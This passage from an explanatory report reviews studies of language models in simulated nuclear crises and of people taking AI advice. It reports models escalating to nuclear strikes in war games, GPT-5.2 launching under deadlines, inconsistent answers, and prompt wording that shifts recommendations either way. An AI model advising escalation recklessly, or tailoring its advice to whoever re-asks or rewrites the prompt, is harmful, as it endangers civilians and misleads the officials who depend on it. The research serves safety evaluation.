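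Training can reduce the harm from stress. In *Training with Anxiety* (2011), Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans had officers practise against opponents who shot back. These officers' aim stopped deteriorating under pressure, and the benefit was still there four months later. Officers who practised on cardboard targets did not get this benefit. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996), Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of similar training and found a correlation of about 0.3 between training and performance under stress, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. That is larger than most of the harms in the table. The tasks differ too much to subtract one effect from the other, and nobody has tested the training on presidents, but the results suggest that the harm is partly avoidable.

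### How far this gives a human baseline

The Nuclear Biscuit cannot be used to measure an error rate because the simulation ends without revealing whether the missiles were real, so it has no right answer. When Borger asked about a cyberattack, his aides could not rule one out. Even if 90 per cent of participants did strike back, the error rate could be 10 or 90 per cent, depending on one's view of launch on warning. People disagree just as much about whether survey respondents are wrong to choose nuclear war over a ground war. Weiner and Kütt write that their results call into question whether a president would decide rationally. The participants' explanations support that doubt better than their choices do, because wanting the ordeal to end is a poor reason for killing 5 million people.

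A different design could measure errors. Researchers could run two versions of the scenario, one with a real attack and one with a false alarm, and plant clues that a careful person could use to tell them apart, such as a radar that detects nothing. They could then count how many people struck back in each version, and give the same versions to an AI system. The results would include both failures to respond to a real attack and strikes launched in response to a false alarm, although the researchers would still have to choose which clues to plant.

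Even a well-designed test would use the wrong people. Princeton students have never run anything comparable to a government. Presidents have spent careers making decisions under pressure, which might make them calmer, or just more confident. Presidents would also believe that the missiles were real. A headset can make a participant's heart race, but the participant knows the danger isn't real, so the small effects found in laboratories may well understate the effects of real terror. Deadlines also seem to change the behaviour of some language models, so time pressure may impair AI as well as people.

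An average may also be the wrong measure. In Slovic's survey, the most punitive people, judged by their views on matters such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as the least punitive. The United States has one president at a time, so an AI system that judged better than the average American could still do worse than a cautious president, or far better than a vengeful one.

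These experiments also lack practised teams, which are the comparison that matters for judging warnings. The International Crisis War Game, described in *Wargames as Data* (2023), comes closer. It puts players with nuclear and cyber expertise into teams, gives each player a role in a national security cabinet, and has them respond to a crisis over three hours. Researchers change one part of the scenario between teams and compare what the teams do with nuclear weapons. The countries are fictional, and no live opponent reacts to a team's moves. Launch on warning does not allow three hours for a decision, so the game is better suited to studying a slow crisis than a warning of 299 missiles. In *Detecting expertise in decision making under pressure*, Thompson, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality test meant to identify people with real expertise in deciding under pressure. A similar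 test for warning crews would be more useful than another sample of students.

Existing studies show that irrelevant details change people's choices. In Slovic's survey, choices differed by eight points between the two orderings. Researchers could give both orderings to an AI adviser and see whether its recommendations shift by more or less than that.

### Better menus, more time and rehearsal

If the wording of a list of options can change the decision, the simplest remedy is to rewrite the list. Weiner wants the briefing to give the choice not to launch as much visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente would also add "pause and verify" and steps to calm the crisis, all on the same page and in the same format. This doesn't require an AI system and can't raise a false alarm. It could tilt the decision towards waiting, but a list containing only strikes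 already tilts it towards launching. No neutral list exists, so a president should probably approve the wording in advance.

Software that draws up the president's options would have the same influence over the president as the officers who draw them up now. It could do harm even if all its facts were correct, by offering three accurately described strikes and no alternative to a strike. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, a report on a European Leadership Network workshop, Pogrebna and Paul warn that AI decision support can introduce its own biases into people's reasoning. Whoever builds such a tool would do well to decide first which kinds of options it should present.

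With more time, people could check the sensors, reach their advisers and recover from the first shock. A president who gave up launching on warning would gain hours, far more than AI could add. Slovic and his co-authors want mandatory time for deliberation and structured dissent, and they argue that no single person should have the authority to order nuclear use. Some of this is impossible within seven minutes, but it would be quite feasible in a slowly escalating war like the one in their survey, where nothing forces a president to decide quickly.

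Rehearsal is the remedy with the best evidence from other fields, but it is the least used in nuclear decision-making. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills, although others sometimes joined table-top discussions or sent somebody in their place. In the exercise that Blair recounts, Carter answered a limited strike with a massive one. An exercise is the best place for a president to find out that he responds this way, because he can discuss it with his advisers the next morning and decide what he would want them to say if it happened again.

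These remedies do not rule out AI, and some would work better with it. A program could play the adversary in a drill, or run through a checklist faster than an officer. But AI should be compared with people who have had the benefit of these remedies. Comparing it with a surprised, unrehearsed person who is given a list of three strikes makes it look better than it should, because the government could help that person decide better for very little money.

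Researchers could compare the remedies by giving some participants a better menu, some an AI adviser, some both and some neither, all in a scenario that is a false alarm. Suppose 40 per cent of people with neither would launch. Detecting a fall to 30 per cent would take about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 altogether, and 350 hours in the simulator at 15 minutes each. Researchers would also need a second set of sessions with a real attack, to check that the remedies had not simply made everyone slower to believe a warning.

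## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can put a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) through the same imaginary crisis thousands of times, which they could never do with people. The two main studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Models used nuclear weapons in almost every game in one study, while no model in the other recommended using them in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Much of this difference comes from what each study counted.

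In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one model at a time controlled eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as nuclear use, according to the researchers' policy brief for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2024). The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers. The same year, Shrivastava and colleagues found that models could change their decisions in a military crisis if someone reworded the prompt or ran it again.

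### Twenty-one games between superpowers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much bigger army. Seven scenarios supplied the reason for the crisis, such as a territorial dispute that allies were watching or a threat to overthrow the government.

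On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder. Payne gave each rung a number, but the models saw only the descriptions:

| Rungs | Number of options | Examples |
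|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic concession |
| 0 | 1 | Return all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, full-scale conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a nuclear threat |
| 450 | 1 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | 2 | Nuclear attacks on a homeland base or on several targets |
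| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities, a final warning |
| 1,000 | 1 | All-out nuclear war |

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. At least one side reached rung 450 or higher in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), and rung 850 or higher in 76 per cent. The rates for individual models are lower, because one player is enough to put a game in the count:

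| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (nuclear signals) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 (tactical use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 (threats to cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the game's random accidents push a nuclear-level move up by one to three rungs. It had chosen the rung numbered 725 in one game and the rung numbered 950 in the other.

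Press accounts of these results differ, partly because the paper uses 95 per cent for both mutual signalling and tactical use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from Payne's university, uses the figure for tactical use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent, which is close to the average of the three models' rates. It also wrongly reports that no model chose all-out war; Gemini did. By June, Singer was writing in AI Frontiers that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions, although the figure is a share of games.

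Even as a share of games, 95 per cent may be slightly too high. Everything from rung 450 upwards counts as tactical use, but rungs 850 and 950 are threats, so a model that jumped straight to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those came from three games in which nobody ever used one, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

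No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

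### Whether the rules reward escalation

The obvious objection to these results is that the game rewards escalation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and it shifts further when the gap between the two actions is bigger. A lead of five points ends the game. Nuclear combat wears down the forces on both sides, but civilian deaths do not affect the score. A player that concedes while its opponent holds firm loses territory, so it isn't surprising that the models never conceded anything.

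The briefings also encourage escalation. According to one, backing down will make allies defect. According to another, which describes a threat of attack, success "requires decisive nuclear action". The leader of one country is described as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, which makes it harder to tell how much of the bravado in a model's reasoning came from that description.

Payne answers that different models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, so the rules didn't dictate the result. However, GPT-5.2's restraint was a losing strategy. It lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline. When escalation is usually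 the better strategy in a test, it is hard to tell a reckless player from a skilful one.

League and Dawson (2026) are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the countries avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, they gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

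League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They think language models' training text contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson estimate that a small experiment, with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, would be enough to start separating these explanations.

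If the objective caused the nuclear use, that is only partly reassuring. An adviser that is peaceful only when it has no goal would not be much use, because a president would normally tell it what the country is trying to achieve, as League and Dawson did in that version.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had built up a winning lead by then, whoever held more territory won. The deadline made little difference to how far Claude and Gemini escalated on average, but GPT-5.2 changed completely:

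| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) highest rung | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached rung 450 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one of the deadline games, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and described nuclear use as "extremely dangerous", but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

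The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few games. But the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the two groups of games also used different scenarios. The games with deadlines included scenarios about regime survival and an imminent nuclear attack, while those without were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges this and argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

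The deadline in Payne's simulations is the closest that published tests have come to putting a model under time stress, but it isn't very close. A person with seven minutes to decide has less time to think, but GPT-5.2 went through the same steps of assessment and prediction on the last turn as on the first. The deadline made waiting less valuable, since there would be no later turn in which to recover. A person who escalated for that reason would be responding to the stakes, not panicking. Researchers could imitate haste by limiting how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Payne did not try.

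The result still matters for decision support because launch on warning imposes the same kind of deadline. A government that tested an adviser only on slow crises might wrongly conclude that it would also be cautious in a crisis lasting half an hour.

### Asking the same question five times

The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), looks more like an exam. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country receiving the advice and adding or removing sentences meant to raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

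In the prompt, the model is an adviser who must pick one option. The escalation scenarios have five options: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. In one example, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes during a war. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued. Many human strategists might well agree, so a nuclear threat in this test isn't necessarily a bad answer.

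The escalation results were:

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
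| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

The first two columns are shares of answers and the last two are shares of prompts. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could produce such a figure, since one that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give five identical answers only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Some disagreements, such as between threatening conventional force and using it, may also matter little. The disagreements in the last column are more worrying. On about a quarter of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options and the randomness in generating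 text had changed. An officer who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until it appeared.

Language models, as ordinarily run, lack some of the consistency that helps simple formulas beat experts. Running the model many times and reporting the spread of its answers is an easy way to recover some of it. However, repetition does not correct a consistent bias. League and Dawson give the example of a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a precise but wrong reading.

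Of the eight models, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it was cautious in some areas and not in others. It was the most likely to recommend no escalation, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often. It refused to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for ERNIE. Nearly every answer from every model opposed building new nuclear weapons.

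### How the country and the wording changed the advice

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option most often for North Korea, in an average of 31 per cent of answers, followed by Pakistan at 20 per cent. The figure for the United States was about 10 per cent. Some of this variation may be sensible. Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. But a model could also be repeating a country's reputation instead of working out what would serve that country best, and it is hard to tell which from the answers alone.

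The extra sentences had smaller effects. In the stronger version, one sentence said that the country's survival was at stake and another said that some people were advocating a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike clearly affected only DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 8.3-point increase is about the size of the eight-point gap that question order produced in Slovic's survey of Americans, but the questions were too different to show whether people or models are easier to sway.

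These modest effects also help with the puzzle about deadlines, because GPT-5.2 is in both studies. If alarming language were enough to make it use nuclear weapons, the sentence about national survival should have had a bigger effect. The change in Payne's games seems more likely to have come from the deadline and the rules about territory, or from some combination of these with the scenario.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by R. Touchent, had nine models play a game between two invented countries, with 11 levels of pressure from passing to a nuclear launch. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game outright. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Touchent presented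 the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching a strike. Jensen and colleagues, who cast the model as an adviser with a list of options, got only six refusals in about 380,000 responses. Whether a model will discuss nuclear use therefore depends heavily on how someone asks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

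The headline numbers are 95 per cent of games and under 2 per cent of answers. A game contains many decisions. Payne's averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 moves, and a single nuclear strike by either player was enough to count. If each move had a 9 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of games would cross it:

*1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95*

The moves were not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely. But the actual share of moves can't have been much higher. An appendix to Payne's paper lists 28 moves at rung 450 or above that were followed by another turn. At most 42 moves came on final turns, so no more than 70 of roughly 650 moves, or 11 per cent, could have reached that level, and some of those were threats.

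This leaves a real difference, and the models themselves are unlikely to explain it. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet it crossed the nuclear threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games. The tests differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Payne's games | The benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Leader of an invented country | Adviser to a real one |
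| Decisions | Up to 40 in a row | One |
| Opponent | Another model, which may escalate | None |
| Options | 30, including a single tactical strike | Five, with one for nuclear use |
| Reward for escalating | Territory and victory | None |

The list of options probably matters a good deal. In the benchmark's China example, the only nuclear option is a first strike launched for fear of losing the whole arsenal, so a model that would have picked one small strike on a military target can't do so. The number of decisions matters as well. Someone answering a single question can threaten and stop there, but in Payne's games the threats usually failed and the model had to decide what to do next.

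The benchmark is closer to decision support in that its models advise rather than command, but Payne's games better reflect the many requests for advice that officials would make in a crisis lasting days. Even if an adviser recommended nuclear use in only 1 per cent of its answers, officials who consulted it 30 times would have a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least one such recommendation. They might easily dismiss it, but they would first have to recognise it as an outlier.

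Both tests leave out options that a good adviser might choose first. Jensen and colleagues note that their models could not request more information, consult allies or negotiate in private. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine existing options or attach conditions to them.

### Comparisons with people

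Payne describes the models' nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares models in a game with leaders in real life. People are also more willing to use nuclear weapons in a simulation than leaders have been in office. In the Nuclear Biscuit, for example, a clear majority of participants struck back. Without results from people playing Payne's game, nobody can say whether 95 per cent is high.

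The best direct comparison of language models with human experts is from 2024 and did not involve nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts first recommended rules for when American forces could fire, then recommended responses as the crisis developed. The researchers then had OpenAI's models of the time simulate teams of players in the same game. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they were more aggressive in some of their choices and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. They also failed to reproduce differences between people, since telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

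These results describe models that are now several generations old. They would be hard to interpret even for new models, because a model that is more aggressive than experts is worse only if the experts were about right. On some questions, the experts may have been too cautious or too aggressive themselves. The comparison does show that a model can agree with experts in general and still disagree with them on the particular choices that could start a war.

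Neither of the larger 2026 studies repeated the comparison with people. All of Payne's players were models. Jensen and colleagues decided against a human baseline because experts disagree so sharply that it would have required answers from a wide range of people, but they recommend one for future research. It would be well worth the expense, because if five officers, or the same officer in five different weeks, also split between nuclear and non-nuclear options on a quarter of the prompts, the models' inconsistency would be a much weaker argument against them.

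### Cutting escalation with fifty words

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that users can make a model much less aggressive with no technical skill. They adapted Rivera's simulation of eight countries and used a small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. They tried two remedies. One was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the prompt. The average escalation score changed as follows:

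| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks were already rare, and none occurred with the last instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model, with ten runs per setting, but they argue convincingly that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed and that studies using default settings may exaggerate it.

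Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the countries achieved their objectives, so their results don't show whether the advice got better. In signal detection terms, the instruction may only have raised the model's threshold for using force without making it any better at telling when force was needed. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate might also do so during a real attack. If a fifty-word instruction can halve escalation, another could presumably increase it, so whoever writes the prompt has a lot of influence over the advice.

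A government would also need to repeat such tests whenever it changed models. Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when Payne's paper appeared in February 2026, and by the end of the year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had all released newer models than those in either study. The newer models may be more or less aggressive. Jensen and colleagues add that a finished product, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the model alone.

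### The few answers that can be marked

Most of this research measures how aggressive a model's advice is and how much that advice varies. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so researchers cannot use them to calculate an error rate to compare with a human one. One exception, which has received little attention, is in Payne's games, where the model predicted its opponent's action before every move and the game then revealed what the opponent did.

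| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction within 50 points of the actual move | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Actual move at least 200 points higher than predicted | 6% | 11% | 8% |

A 50-point margin is generous at the bottom of the ladder, where it covers the distance from border raids to all-out conventional war. The second row is more important because it covers the times the model badly underestimated its opponent. Several of these came near a deadline. Twice, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually made threats without carrying them out, predicted that it would do so again, and was then hit by a nuclear attack. People could be given the same records and asked to predict the same moves. Until some do, we can't tell from these figures whether models predict an opponent's moves better or worse than an intelligence analyst would.

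The random accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, are a little like false alarms. The opposing player could not see that the move was unintended. Payne reports that the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, as people often do, and that no model told its opponent that a move had been a mistake. But under the game's rules, at least 85 per cent of nuclear-level moves were intended, so a player that assumed intent would usually be right. Excusing every surprise as an accident would mean missing a lot of real aggression. A fair assessment of the models would have to count both the accidents they mistook for deliberate moves and the deliberate moves they mistook for accidents.

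The scenario closest to a nuclear warning begins with intelligence that the opponent is preparing a massive first strike and may launch within hours. The briefing makes no distinction between the two countries, so both players seem to have received it, although neither had decided to attack. In one game, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, saying that the intelligence had "significant gaps". In another, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, after GPT-5.2 had issued three final warnings and started using nuclear weapons. Payne did not include a version in which the first strike was really coming, so these games cannot show whether Claude's doubts reflected good judgement or a tendency to dismiss every warning.

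## When people decide with AI advice

Testing an AI model on its own leaves out the person who would use it. No declared American plan lets AI decide alone whether to launch nuclear weapons. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as Shanahan reports. The relevant comparison is therefore between people working alone and the same people working with AI. An accurate system could make their decisions worse if they trusted it in the wrong cases, and a mediocre one could improve their decisions by catching mistakes they would have missed.

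### Too much trust, too little trust and lost skill

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as a false warning of attack. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, so an officer could miss a real attack.

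Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a system's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example, though its crew seem to have misread the combat system's data rather than distrusted it.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and lose it when they defer to AI. They don't measure this loss, but their argument is plausible for missile warning. Officers at Buckley assess several launches in a quiet shift, and they would get less practice if software handled the routine ones. A trial in the first month would not detect the problem, but a warning centre could look for it by running some exercises each year with the software switched off.

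### When the second check depends on the first

Suppose an AI system raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and commanders act only if an officer agrees with it. An officer who judges the evidence independently would wrongly agree with 2 per cent of those false alarms. Together they would err in 0.02 per cent of cases:

*0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002*

Now suppose the officer has come to trust the system and accepts 80 per cent of its false alarms:

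*0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008*

The pair now errs in 0.8 per cent of cases, forty times as often as before. Separate tests of the AI and the unaided officer would still give the same scores, so a planner who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of forty.

Even so, the officer may do better with the AI than without it. If the officer alone would raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of harmless cases, 0.8 per cent is an improvement. But the AI alone would have erred in 1 per cent of cases, so over-reliance removes most of the protection that human approval was supposed to add.

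Loss of skill does similar damage, even when the officer does not trust the AI too much. If an officer who is out of practice would independently agree with 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 2 per cent, the pair errs in 0.2 per cent of cases, ten times as often.

Agreeing with the AI is sometimes right. If the AI recognises 99 per cent of attacks and an officer judging independently recognises 95 per cent, only about 94 per cent will be recognised by both, so requiring them to agree means missing more attacks than either would alone. If the officer instead accepted 99 per cent of the AI's correct alarms, the two would agree on about 98 per cent of attacks. A good supervisor accepts nearly all correct alarms and very few false ones. To test whether people can do this, researchers have to show them both correct and false alarms.

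### A crisis in which the AI and the data disagreed

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

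Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao controlled their content. Some of these people got sensible advice in all four early crises. For the rest, the AI made one glaring mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

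| Advice available | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with a good record | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one glaring mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages fit launches by three of 34 people, 11 of 35 and four of 44. With groups this small, the true effect of the reliable AI could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. If people in the earlier calculation accepted 31 per cent of an AI's false alarms, the pair would err about 16 times as often as a pair whose errors were independent.

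Participants had some reason to trust an adviser that had been right four times, but four correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent. The AI also based its assessment only on the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves.

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about nuclear officers. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and there was only one test crisis. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so people may have been deferring to any confident adviser, not to AI in particular.

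Tao suggests that real decision-makers might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful because they would be under more stress and have thousands of indicators to read. They might also have used the system for years without seeing it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An AI adviser with an excellent peacetime record could therefore be harder to supervise than one with a mixed record.

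Seeing the AI fail once brought participants' launches back down to the level of people without AI. This is encouraging, but participants may have stopped listening to the AI rather than become better at judging its advice. To tell which, Tao would have needed a version of the fifth crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

Two language models also took the test, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-4 launched in 40 per cent of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90 per cent. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data as the reason and did not mention the advice, though it had never launched on the data alone. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second AI would be an independent check on the first. Tao recommends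 training AI advisers differently and keeping each from seeing the others' output.

### Recognising aircraft in a few seconds

A much larger experiment used a task with clear right answers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. After answering, most then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

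People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when an AI advised them. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice question right switched 18 per cent of the time on AI advice, while those who had got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time.

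Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice and then switched between a right and a wrong answer, the share who moved to the right one was higher for those with a stronger background in AI, rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. So familiarity with AI may help people choose when to trust it, as well as changing how much they trust it.

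Kahn and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 with the most relevant participants of any study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for members of the public.

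Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and participants were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but something else that distinguishes cadets from the public may explain it.

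Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates under-reliance. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that it included people who were already right and had no reason to change. Cadets would have been right at the start more often, so they may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

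A cadet looking at an aircraft for ten seconds is still in a very different situation from a warning crew assessing a missile attack. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. No participant had to notice a threat that the AI had not flagged, so the results don't show how often people with AI would miss an attack.

### When advice improves decisions

In most experiments, people do better with AI than without it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to writing. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

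However, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a president does when picking from a list of strikes. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54.

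Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

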